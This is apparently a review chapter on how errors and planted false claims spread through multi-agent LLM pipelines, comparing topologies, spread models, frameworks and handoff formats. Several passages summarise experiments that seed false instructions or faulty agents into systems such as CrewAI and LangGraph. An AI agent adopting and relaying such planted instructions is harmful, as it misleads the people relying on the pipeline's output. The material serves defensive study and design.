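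For a pipeline without loops, it is better to multiply the rates at which links pass on errors along each route. In the earlier seeded trial, the planted figure accounted for 66 percentage points of the forecasting agent's adoption rate. If all four of the retailer's links passed on errors at that rate, a false figure from the first agent would reach the fifth in about 19% of runs (0.66⁴). Multiplying magnifies errors in the measured rate. With 60 seeded runs, a rate of 66% is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so the result could be anywhere from 9% to 37%.

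An error is more likely to reach an agent when there are several routes to it. If β is 0.5, an error that must pass through one intermediate agent reaches the final agent 25% of the time. With three intermediate agents in parallel, the chance that the error gets through by at least one route is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%.

### Fitting the model to real agents

*From Spark to Fire* estimated β and δ by running five agents for five rounds in four topologies, with 20 trials of each. It planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained that exact codeword. It then chose the values of β and δ that best reproduced the average share of infected agents in each round.

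| Topology | Spectral radius ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | βρ(A) − δ | Infected agents at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | −0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some reverse links | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.020 | −0.02 to 1.45 | 82% |
| Complete graph | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.46 | 98% |

The spectral radii and the differences follow from the graph definitions in the paper's appendix. The main text calls the second topology "layered", but the appendix defines it as a one-way chain. This chain is the only topology for which the condition clearly predicts fading (a negative difference), but 92% of its agents ended up with the codeword. The third topology's radius depends on which reverse links the team randomly added.

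The fitted values are a poor guide to how false claims spread. A codeword has no meaning, so agents have no reason to doubt it, and copying it differs from adopting an error. The fit also started all five agents at the average level observed after the first round, although the codeword had entered at one agent, and an error's entry point matters a great deal in a chain. A close fit was also fairly easy to achieve, because the two adjustable numbers had to match only four later rounds.

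When the model was fitted to logs of attacks that planted false instructions in realistic tasks, its typical error was about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codeword. β was 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph, although both frameworks had a star topology. The attacks succeeded in 42% of runs on CrewAI and almost all runs on LangGraph. A designer therefore can't look up β for a star and has to measure it in the pipeline concerned.

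Even with loops, the condition can mislead. In one mesh, a layer that checks messages reduced β from 0.26 to 0.05 and the final share of infected agents from 76% to 17%. The condition still predicted spread with the layer, as it did without it, because the fitted δ was zero in the protected runs and any positive β counts as growth when agents never drop the claim. The layer slowed the spread, and the runs ended before the error got far.

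The paper calls the indicator a "theoretical heuristic" and warns against treating it as a calibrated prediction of risk. It also advises against using the ratio βρ(A)/δ when δ is close to zero, as it is in several of the fits above, because the ratio then becomes enormous.

### Spectral predictions for a chain, a star and a mesh

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) tested whether numbers of this kind can rank topologies before anyone runs them. The small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to make 12 updates, under fixed rules, to a record containing a number, a letter and a level. In the chain, one agent made each update. In the star, four agents proposed each update and a judge combined their proposals. In the mesh, four agents read each other's proposals, revised their own and then took a majority vote. Each topology ran 100 times.

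Parks and Alharthi scaled each agent's links in the matrix *A* to add up to 1, then summed the influence over routes of every length, giving each further step 90% of the weight of the previous one. They took three numbers from the resulting matrix, and expected the first, the spectral radius, to predict the total error over the 12 steps. The spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues in absolute value, was supposed to predict how quickly agents came to agree. The condition number, a measure of how unevenly the matrix magnifies changes, was supposed to predict how far the final number moved when the input number changed by 15.

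| | Chain | Star | Mesh | Reported rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Predicted:* spectral radius | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | |
| *Measured:* total error | 2,094 | 1,184 | 1,241 | −1.0 |
| *Predicted:* spectral gap | 0.00 | 9.00 | 9.23 | |
| *Measured:* change in disagreement (lower is faster agreement) | 0.27 | −3.44 | −1.66 | +0.5 |
| *Predicted:* condition number | 9.95 | 28.61 | 13.00 | |
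| *Measured:* shift in the final number | 238 | 444 | 247 | +1.0 |

The chain was the most stable topology according to its spectral radius, but it accumulated the largest total error. Parks and Alharthi explain that every agent in a chain adds a small mistake and no agent averages the mistakes out. Averaging four independent proposals should halve the typical error, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number averaged. The chain's actual error was 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's.

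This does not directly contradict the growth condition, which concerns one error that agents pass on, because total error here consists mostly of fresh mistakes. The test with the changed input is closer to a seeded trial, and there the chain did about as well as the mesh and better than the star. The total error comparison also involves a difference besides topology. Going by the task description, the chain made 12 model calls per run, the star 60 and the mesh 96, so some of the improvement may come from doing the work several times.

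The condition number's success is weak evidence too, because three topologies can be ordered in only six ways, and a useless predictor would get the order right one time in six. The gap between chain and mesh was also only 10 points, with a standard deviation of about 200 within each topology. The reported correlation of −1.0 for the spectral radius is overstated, because the predictions for star and mesh were identical. Parks and Alharthi describe their work as a case study and say that three ranks have essentially no statistical power.

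### Enough links for accuracy, few enough for containment

Fewer links have looked safer so far, but an agent that sees several independent answers can outvote its own mistake. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) combines the two effects and examines whether any graph can meet both an accuracy target and a limit on the spread of errors.

To calculate accuracy, they assume that each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and one answer from each neighbour, and that the answers are independent and equally likely to be right. If each answer is right 65% of the time, a vote over three answers is right about 72% of the time. Reaching 90% takes 17 answers, so every agent needs at least 16 links. Accuracy improves only when links are added in pairs, because an even number of answers can produce a tie, and breaking ties at random cancels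 the benefit of the extra answer.

For containment, they use a more detailed spread model in which an agent can receive a claim without using it, or reject it and remember the correction. If all agents behave alike, early spread depends on

R = q × τ × ρ(A).

Here *q* is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim, and τ (tau) is the total exposure one link carries while the sender holds the claim. *R* plays the same role as βρ(A)/δ, so a claim fades if *R* is below 1.

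The two requirements are related because, in a graph with two-way links, the spectral radius is never smaller than the average number of links per agent. If every agent needs 16 links, the radius is at least 16, and the safest arrangement gives each agent exactly 16. The results for 32 agents and τ = 0.12 are below.

| Chance of adoption (q) | R with 16 links each | Links allowed by containment | Links that meet both requirements |
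|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | up to 31 (everyone linked) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | up to 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | up to 12 | none |

Once *q* passes about 0.52, no graph can meet the target. The designer then has to make individual agents more accurate, make them less likely to adopt claims, or lower the target.

Niu and colleagues then simulated 21,000 runs with 32 agents and counted a run as a cascade if at least seven agents adopted the error. With *q* at 1/3, cascades occurred in 4.6% of runs at 16 links (where *R* is 0.64) and in 19.6% at 30 links (where *R* is 1.20). At least with 32 agents, the threshold of 1 is therefore not a sharp cutoff, since some errors cascaded below it and most did not above it.

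### When each sender has a fixed budget

The upper limit on links assumes that every new link adds exposure. If a sender instead divides a fixed total budget *b* equally among its recipients, each gets *b*/16 when there are 16 and *b*/30 when there are 30, but the total is still *b*. The expected number of new adoptions from one sender is therefore *q* × *b*, however many recipients it has. Niu and colleagues prove that *R* equals *qb* for any topology in which every agent has at least one recipient, so the number of links no longer affects the threshold.

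In the simulations with a fixed budget and *q* at 2/3, *R* was 1.2 at every density, but the share of runs with a cascade ranged from 16% to 28% depending on density. The proof does not cover a one-way chain, because the last agent has no recipient.

Which assumption fits depends on how the pipeline handles messages. If an agent writes one report that all the others read in full, adding a reader does not weaken the report for the others, so the first version seems more realistic. A fixed budget would suit an agent that can answer only ten questions per run, no matter how many agents ask. But correct answers would then be diluted too, so extra links may not bring the full gain in accuracy.

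### A test with grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues also tested the effect of extra links on a real model, using six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 and 36 invented questions with two possible answers each. They connected the copies in a ring with two links each, a denser graph with four, or a complete graph with five. They then planted a wrong answer in one copy and asked each of the others for a decision when the error first reached it. They tracked the first step of the spread for all 36 questions and the full cascade for 12.

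| Links per agent | Mean adoptions in the first step | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted | Share of the other five agents that ever adopted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.667 | one third | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | one third | 0.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | one third | 0.333 |

More links led to more adoptions because more agents saw the error, while the chance that an exposed agent adopted it stayed at one third. That rate follows from the experiment's design. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90, and the wrong report from a peer always had a stated reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the report with the higher stated reliability and answered "unsure" when the two were equal. The rate was one third because two of the six agents had a private source rated below 0.80.

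The levelling off at 0.333 has a similar explanation. In the complete graph, every agent sees the error at once, so every agent that could adopt it did. Four links were already enough to reach the same agents. In the ring, agents that rejected the error or were unsure sometimes kept it from reaching another susceptible agent. Niu and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as a controlled test of instruction-following rather than an estimate of how readily models believe each other. It confirms that their procedure works as intended, but a designer can't use it to estimate *q*.

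### Agents that make the same mistakes

The accuracy calculation needs 17 independent answers, and models that share training data or a base model rarely provide them. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how much a vote loses. If *N* answers have a correlation of *r* with each other, they are worth roughly

N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

independent ones. At *r* = 0.5, 17 answers are worth 1.9, and no number of additional answers brings the total above 2. For all 32 agents together to be worth 17 independent answers, the correlation would have to be below about 0.03. The formula describes how much the vote varies and converts only approximately into accuracy, but under realistic correlations the 90% target in the example is probably out of reach for any graph.

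Measured correlations are much higher than 0.03. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of three models from different developers. Each model was right about 82% of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it did worse than that. Parks and Alharthi give an upper bound of only 0.06, although their formula and the ratio of 1.77 imply about 0.09. These figures may be lower because random slips in arithmetic are less alike than shared misconceptions. Even so, 32 answers with a correlation of 0.06 to 0.09 are worth only about 8 to 11 independent ones.

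*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared misconceptions can weaken a majority vote. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors only partly explain this gap, because the vote included weaker models. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

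Voting can still work in some tasks. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out that if wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right one can be the most common even when fewer than half of the agents find it. In mathematics, agents can also check each other's steps instead of voting. A designer would do best to measure accuracy at a few numbers of links and use the resulting curve instead of the formula.

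Correlation affects the spread calculation just as it affects the compounding sum for fresh mistakes. If the four receiving agents in the chain all reject the same 8% of errors, the chance of an error reaching the fifth agent is 92%, instead of the 72% expected if they rejected errors independently. For the same reason, the retailer's estimate is 19%, but the true figure could be as high as 66%. Planting the error at the first agent and checking whether it reaches the fifth would measure the spread without assuming independence.

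## Choosing which agents may pass messages to which

An agent can't adopt an error that never reaches it, so leaving out a link between two agents is the simplest firebreak, and it adds no runtime overhead. But a missing link also blocks corrections and useful findings, and experiments have produced conflicting results about which topologies limit the spread of errors. Chains had the least error spread in one experiment and the largest loss of performance in another. Much of the conflict stems from differences in where the error entered, which agent's answer counted as the result, and what each agent could read besides its neighbours' messages.

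### Five common topologies

In a *chain*, each agent reads only the output of the agent before it, so an error at the first agent can reach all the others. An error at the last agent goes straight into the result without reaching any other agent. The last agent receives only the information about the original material that earlier agents passed on, and it cannot send a correction back if it detects a problem.

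In a *star*, a central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others, which can't message each other. An error at the hub can reach every other agent in one hop, while an error at an outer agent has to get past the hub to reach the others. If one outer agent has last year's sales figures and another is making a forecast, the second gets the figures only if the hub identifies that they are needed and passes them on.

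A *tree* is a star with levels. A top agent might direct two team leaders, each of whom directs two workers. A worker's error reaches the other team only if both its own leader and the top agent adopt it. Useful details must take the same route, and an agent at any level may drop them.

A *mesh* is the complete graph described earlier. Errors and corrections can both reach any agent in one hop, and each agent has a lot to read.

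A *shared message pool* is a common store, such as a group chat or a project folder, that agents write to and read from. If every agent reads the whole pool, each can in effect pass messages to every other, as in a mesh. A diagram of the pool looks like a star, but the store at the center doesn't reject anything. Entries also stay in the pool, so agents that join later will read them. A designer can let each agent read only certain kinds of entry, but an agent may then miss one it needs.

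The table compares these topologies for seven agents, assuming that each agent that adopts the error tries once to pass it on over each of its links, and that each try has a 50% chance of success.

| Topology | One-way links | Other agents that adopt an error from the first or central agent | Other agents that adopt an error from the last or an outer agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain | 6 | 1.0 | 0 |
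| Two-way tree | 12 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Two-way star | 12 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Mesh | 42 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Pool that everyone reads | 42 in effect | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The tree and the star have the same number of links, but an error at the star's hub spreads to 50% more agents than one at the top of the tree. In the mesh, almost every agent adopts the error because each receives it from several others.

These differences depend on agents rejecting some of what they read. If agents adopt everything, an error reaches every agent it has a route to, which is all seven in each of these topologies unless the error starts partway down the chain.

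### Removing links one at a time

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both the harm and the benefit of links between agents. They gave six copies of GPT-3.5 different roles and had them answer questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They started from a full graph of 15 links, in which each agent reads the output of every agent before it in a fixed order, and removed links at random until only a chain of 5 was left.

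For each topology, the team collected 500 questions that the agents had answered correctly as a group and 500 that they had answered incorrectly. On the correct set, the team forced one agent to give a wrong answer. On the incorrect set, it put the right answer into one agent's prompt. It then checked whether the group's final answer changed.

Their measure gives an agent an effect of 1 if changing its output flips the final answer between right and wrong, and 0 if it does not. The score for the topology is

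score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (effectᵢ / √dᵢ),

where *N* is the number of agents and *dᵢ* is the number of links that agent *i* has. A flip caused by an agent with one link adds 1 to the sum, and a flip caused by an agent with four links adds 0.5. The team reduced the weight of well-connected agents because it expects them to have more influence anyway.

The chain lowered the score for forced errors by up to 19% compared with the full graph. The full graph raised the score for forced correct answers by 10.5%. Accuracy on the questions was highest with an intermediate number of links between agents.

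Shen and colleagues do not say whether the two percentages are relative or absolute. If the full graph's error score were 0.40, a relative cut of 19% would leave 0.32, and a cut of 19 percentage points would leave 0.21.

Under either reading, the weighting makes the percentages understate how much the topologies differ. Every agent in the full graph has five links, so the score can't exceed 1/√5 (about 0.45) even if every forced error flips the answer, while in the chain it could reach 0.80. If the percentages are relative and all agents are equally influential, forced errors flipped the final answer about 2.2 times as often in the full graph as in the chain, and forced correct answers did so about twice as often. The extra links therefore seem to have spread errors and correct answers in similar proportions, so whether they help depends on which the agents produce more often.

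Shen and colleagues therefore recommend many links around agents that are usually right and few around those that often make mistakes. This requires knowing how reliable each agent is. AgentPrune and AgentDropout, two published methods that learn which links or agents to remove, were no better than random graphs with a moderate number of links at limiting errors while letting good answers spread. Shen and colleagues' own method designs a topology for each question by simulating how errors spread on a sparse graph and how good answers spread on a dense one. They report better accuracy and lower communication overhead on six benchmarks.

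Some of the flips may be ordinary variation between runs, because the team compared each altered run with the original run and not with a clean rerun.

### The same seed in six frameworks

*From Spark to Fire* tracked a seeded error through six software frameworks for building multi-agent pipelines. The error was an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. The team put it in one agent's system instructions, the standing directions an agent receives before any messages, and counted how many agents ended up repeating or relying on it.

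| Framework | Topology | Agents | Average final reach |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

Topology mostly affected how fast the seeded error spread. In chains, agents adopted it one after another. In stars, it spread to many more agents as soon as the hub adopted it, and in meshes nearly every agent had it within three steps. Giving an agent the role of reviewer did not reliably stop the error.

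The starting position made a much larger difference. When the team planted the seed at the hub of a star, it reached all agents in both CrewAI and LangGraph. When they planted it at an outer agent, average reach was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. *From Spark to Fire* concludes that LangGraph's hub works as a strict barrier between the outer agents.

The low figures may overstate how well the hub filters errors. If these runs also had four agents, the seeded agent alone would account for a reach of 25%. An average of 9.7% would then mean that in many runs the seeded agent did not express the error. LangGraph's hub decides which agent works next, so it may never have selected the seeded one in those runs. A designer repeating the test should count only the runs in which the seeded outer agent sent the error to the hub.

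The experiment also used a strong form of exposure, since agents tend to treat their system instructions as orders. In a separate test, the team inserted false claims as ordinary messages. These reached the final result in no more than about 12% of runs for almost every combination of framework and task, but in 47% for MetaGPT on calculation problems. The two tests used different claims and counted different outcomes, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, it seems best to treat the 100% results as showing where an error can spread, and to measure separately how often it does.

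### Which agent ends up in the centre

Some systems let agents choose whom to listen to. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) grew such networks over 100 steps. At each step, one agent wrote a message to persuade another, and the recipient decided how much text, how many rounds and how much reasoning effort to allow the new link. They then held the network fixed and ran five rounds of communication on 50 questions.

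They report that hallucinations (fabricated claims) from central agents spread faster and to more agents, while those from outer agents often stayed contained. True evidence from central agents also spread further. This agrees with the hub experiments but supports them only weakly, because the discussion gives no figures for central versus outer agents. The caption of the accompanying plot describes a different comparison, between networks with reliable agents in the centre and networks with unreliable ones there.

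The results on which agents become central are more useful to a designer. When all agents used the same model, those instructed to explain attracted more attention than those instructed to verify. This generally held even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. In debates, agents using Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite came to dominate agents using the more capable Gemini-3.5-Flash. The experiment contributed to such imbalances by offering already prominent types of agent as partners more often.

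A pipeline that forms its own links could put a weak model where its mistakes spread furthest and leave the verifiers at the edge. Reducing the flow from explainers to verifiers made answers modestly more truthful when the central agents were the less reliable ones, but made them less truthful when the central agents were the more capable ones. If a designer knows which agent is most reliable, assigning it the central position is probably better than letting the agents decide.

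### Coordinators that compare answers

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six existing systems. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its role so that it would make subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes into its messages.

| Structure | Systems | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---:|
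| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
| Flat, with messages in both directions | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |

The order was the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and for both kinds of fault. (The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, but still ranks them first.)

The systems differ in more than their links, which may explain why these results seem to favour hierarchies over chains. In both linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code and a tester downstream produced the final output. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge reads both answers, so the judge sees a sound answer alongside the faulty one. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer. A hierarchy in which every worker has a different job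 would not have this advantage.

The systems also did different tasks: one linear and one flat system did only coding, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. Faulty agents reduced performance by 22.6% in coding but only 4.7% in translation, so the difference in tasks may have widened the gap between the hierarchical systems and the others, though it can't easily explain why the linear group did so much worse than the flat one.

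Hierarchies are also vulnerable at the top. MetaGPT scored 22.0 in coding when its product manager was made faulty, compared with 26.8 when its engineer was. Camel scored 25.3 with a fault in the agent that gives instructions and 29.3 with a fault in the agent that follows them.

In one Camel run, an inserted mistake improved the result. The program already contained a bug, and the new mistake was obvious enough that the second agent asked for a correction. The first agent then fixed both errors. This was possible because the second agent could send the work back, which a one-way chain does not allow.

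Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, architecture and task. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent layouts, none of them a chain: stars, meshes, stars with some links between outer agents, and groups whose agents worked separately before a program joined their outputs without comparing them.

Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times in the separate groups but 4.4 times in the stars, because the hub in a star checks the work before combining it. These figures come from an analysis of token use and estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not how often the groups failed. Kim and colleagues also compared failure rates directly and found that the groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

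*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple calculation of how much a checking hub reduces failures. If *n* agents each do a different subtask, each fails with probability *p*, and one uncaught error spoils the result, then the result fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With four agents and a 5% failure rate, the result fails 18.5% of the time, 3.7 times as often as one agent. If a hub catches 70% of the errors, *p* falls to 1.5% and the result fails 5.9% of the time, 1.2 times as often as one agent without a hub.

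The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the hub makes none of its own. It also shows that *n* separate agents can multiply the failure rate by at most *n*. A 17.2-fold increase in actual failures would therefore take at least 18 agents, which is another reason not to read Kim and colleagues' figure as such an increase.

Which topology finished the most tasks depended on the type of work:

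| Task | Single agent | Star | Mesh |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |

In financial analysis, several agents could research different aspects of a company at once, but each step in the Minecraft task depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. In a star arrangement, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting job was necessary. All the systems had the same total budget, so messages between agents used resources that the single agent spent on the task.

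The star also had more coordination overhead than the mesh. Relative to a single agent, the overhead was 285% in the star, 263% in the mesh, and 58% for agents that worked separately.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce success once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models they tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More capable models have since appeared, so single agents probably exceed that level on more tasks now. Where one agent can do closely connected steps by itself, the designer can avoid handoffs.

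### Why the results on chains disagree

Suppose six agents form a chain, and each has a 70% chance of passing an error on to the next. The same chain can look safe or dangerous depending on where the error starts and what the tester counts.

| Where the error starts | Average reach | Last agent adopts it | More than half of the agents adopt it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First agent | 49% | 17% | 34% |
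| Last agent | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Average over all six agents | 36% | 49% | 17% |

An error at the first agent spreads widely but seldom reaches the last agent. If the pipeline returns the last agent's answer, an error there always makes the result wrong, even though it spreads to no other agent. If the pipeline takes a majority vote instead, the last agent's error does no harm by itself.

Shen and colleagues averaged over starting positions and counted changes in the final answer. *From Spark to Fire* planted an error in an agent at the start and measured how far it spread. The error was so strong that most agents in the chains adopted it. A chain offers little protection against such an error because it relies on agents along the way to reject it. In Self-collaboration, one of Huang and colleagues' linear systems, the faulty coder was the second of three agents, so an error could reach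 the tester that delivered the result in only one handoff.

Shen and colleagues also gave every agent the original question along with its neighbours' answers, so an agent that doubted a neighbour could work out its own answer. The retailer's forecasting agent, by contrast, receives the figure 14,000 but not the sales report. A chain in which only the first agent sees the evidence is therefore likely to do worse than the MMLU experiment suggests.

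A chain therefore seems reasonable when errors mostly enter early and later agents have evidence of their own. When later agents depend entirely on earlier ones, the designer could have two agents read the report separately and a third compare their figures. This adds a link and a second reading, but it lets the third agent notice when the figures differ. Adding links between the forecasting and purchasing agents would not help in the same way, because neither has seen the report.

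### Links missing from the diagram

The two chains in *From Spark to Fire* had more links than a strict chain, in which each agent reads only the previous agent's output. In the LangChain pipeline, each agent received the accumulated output of all earlier agents, and MetaGPT's later agents also read several earlier documents. Four agents have three links in a strict chain, but six if each agent reads everything written before its turn.

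The extra links can make an error much more likely to spread. Suppose an error made by the first agent has a 50% chance of crossing each link. In the strict chain, the fourth agent adopts it 12.5% of the time. If every agent reads all earlier output, the fourth agent adopts it about 73% of the time, because it may pick up the error from any of the other three.

Shared memory, files and databases also create a link from every agent that can write to them to every agent that can read them. If the retailer's five agents can all edit and read one project folder, they have 20 one-way links, even if the diagram shows a chain with four. Memory that persists between runs links agents in earlier runs to agents in later ones. A search tool also links two agents if one can publish a page that the other later finds.

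To find out which links a pipeline really has, a designer can compare the diagram with what each agent receives.

1. List every place where an agent can leave text, including logs, caches, file names and search indexes, and note which agents can read it.
2. Save the complete input of every model call and record which agent wrote each part. Draw a link from each writer to each reader.
3. Put a random codeword in one agent's output and search the other agents' inputs for it. Do this for every agent, and check the following run as well.
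4. Remove a link from the pipeline and repeat the search. If the codeword still arrives, it has another route.

A text search is suitable here because the only question is what arrived, although it is a poor test of adoption. It can miss a link if an agent summarises the text and leaves out the codeword. A distinctive, harmless fact, such as an invented product colour, is more likely to survive a summary.

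Even a complete map of the links can't explain every shared error, because agents that use the same search source or the same model can make the same mistake without exchanging messages. Huang and colleagues note that most multi-agent systems use one model for all their agents. If the retailer has two copies of a model read the same badly scanned report, both may read 1,400 as 14,000, and the comparing agent will see two figures that agree.

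The designer can measure this by running the two readers separately on the same reports and counting how often both are wrong. If each misreads 10% of reports and their errors are unrelated, both will misread about 1%, so the second reader exposes nine out of ten of the first reader's mistakes. If both misread the same 6% and arrive at the same wrong figures, the second reader exposes only four out of ten.

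Cutting links has no effect on such errors. Using a model from another developer to read the report may help somewhat, although models from different developers also share many mistakes. Comparing the figure with the warehouse's record of filters shipped would probably help more, since a bad scan of the sales report can't have affected that record.

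## Deciding what each handoff carries

After choosing which agents may exchange messages, a designer has to decide what those messages may contain. Suppose the retailer's first agent sends the forecasting agent this:

> Water filters had an exceptional month, with 14,000 sold. Demand is clearly accelerating, so the forecast should be generous. Large orders of filters don't need approval.

The message mixes a misread figure with an interpretation, a piece of advice and a claim about permissions, and the forecasting agent can't trace any of them to a source. The agent might discount the message or copy all of it into its own. Experiments have shown both outcomes. A distortion lost more than half its strength over two handoffs in one experiment, while a planted error usually survived three handoffs in another.

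### A slanted judgement that faded

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, built chains of three agents that judged whether voters should recall Taiwanese officials (remove them before their term ends). The 32 cases came from the 2025 recall campaigns. Each agent gave a verdict from −3 (strongly oppose the recall) to +3 (strongly support it), a confidence level and a short reason, and passed all three to the next agent. The team rescaled the verdicts to run from −1 to +1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.33.

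All the agents received the same official evidence, drawn from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook pages. The first agent also saw ten real comments from the social network Threads, and these leaned heavily towards recall. The question has no agreed right answer, so the team ran every chain with and without the comments and measured how much the verdicts changed.

The comments shifted the first agent's verdict by 0.171, or about half a step. The shift fell to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, a 54% reduction over two handoffs. The first handoff removed 39% of the shift, but the second removed only 26% of what was left, so a longer chain might not remove all of it. Hsu and colleagues claim that later agents move towards their own reading of the evidence, but not that they reach it.

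When every agent saw the comments, the shift at the second and third agents was 0.032 higher on average, at about 0.12. This was still below the first agent's 0.171. Hiding the comments from later agents therefore reduced the shift, but some of the fading happened even when those agents could see them.

Hsu and colleagues favour *re-anchoring* as the explanation, in which a receiver with its own evidence moves partway back from the inherited verdict towards the one its evidence supports. To look for this, they also had each model judge each case from the official evidence alone. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the inherited verdict differed from the receiver's own. The receiver kept the inherited verdict in 58% of these handoffs. On average, it moved 24% of the way back to its own verdict.

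Receivers made larger corrections when the two verdicts were further apart, moving 0.128 when the gap was one step and 0.222 when it was three or more. If these figures use the −1 to +1 scale, receivers closed about 38% of a one-step gap but at most 22% of the widest gaps. A badly distorted verdict would then keep a larger share of its distortion than a slightly distorted one.

Partial correction also works better for opinions than for figures. If the forecasting agent found 1,400 in the sales report and moved 24% of the way there from 14,000, it would use 10,976, still almost eight times too high. When figures conflict, the agent has to choose one or report the conflict.

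The handoffs in this experiment encouraged correction by presenting the earlier verdict as "for reference only" and telling the receiver to form its own judgement from the evidence. Agents without that instruction may correct less. The experiment covered only three agents in a row, one political topic and one language. The team did not measure how the relay affects accuracy, delay or token use when nobody is manipulating it, and did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and writes comments to survive it. With comments that leaned against recall, the initial shift fell by 29%, but that shift was only 0.066, too small to distinguish from chance.

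### A false name that survived

In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026), the agents had nothing to compare the message with. Each chain ran for six hops and started from a short brief containing twelve invented facts, such as the name of a task's owner and a deadline in days. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to reissue the whole brief in the same format. DeepSeek-v4-flash, a strong model, used each message to answer twelve questions without seeing the original brief, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

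When the same strong model also relayed the messages, the final message contained at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five formats. Making the agents analyse the brief at every hop lengthened the messages by 24% to 53% but changed the accuracy by less than two percentage points. A small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters kept only 81.7% of the facts in the best format and 61.2% in the worst.

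Zeng also searched the messages for the exact wording of each fact, which shows where the small model lost them:

| Format | Facts found after one hop | After six hops |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact, name and number exactly | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| JSON (a common data format) with six fixed headings | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Lines of subject, relation and object | 83.0% | 64.5% |
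| A flat list of labels and values | 72.5% | 59.3% |

The small model lost many facts when it first converted the brief to JSON, but few after that. Fixed headings may help because each fact goes under the same heading at every hop. The model's familiarity with JSON from its training could also explain the result. Prose with the precision instruction kept more facts than JSON through all six hops, but if losses continued at the same rates, JSON would overtake it after nine or ten.

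To test what happens to an error, Zeng used the small model and replaced the owner's name after the third hop with a name that appeared nowhere else in the brief. One copy of the chain continued with the false name and another with the true one. Three hops later, the false name remained in 83% to 100% of the altered copies, depending on the format, and the true name remained in 86% to 100% of the unaltered ones. The formats preserved true and false names about equally well. The flat list lost the false name most often, but it also lost the most facts overall.

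The false name caused no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. But with only 28 to 37 chains per format, the results do not rule out a loss of up to 13 percentage points in free prose and 10 in the flat list. The name was an easy case because no other fact depended on it. The forecast, the purchase quantity and the choice of supplier all depend on the retailer's sales figure, so a false figure could do much more harm.

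### What the receiver can compare the message with

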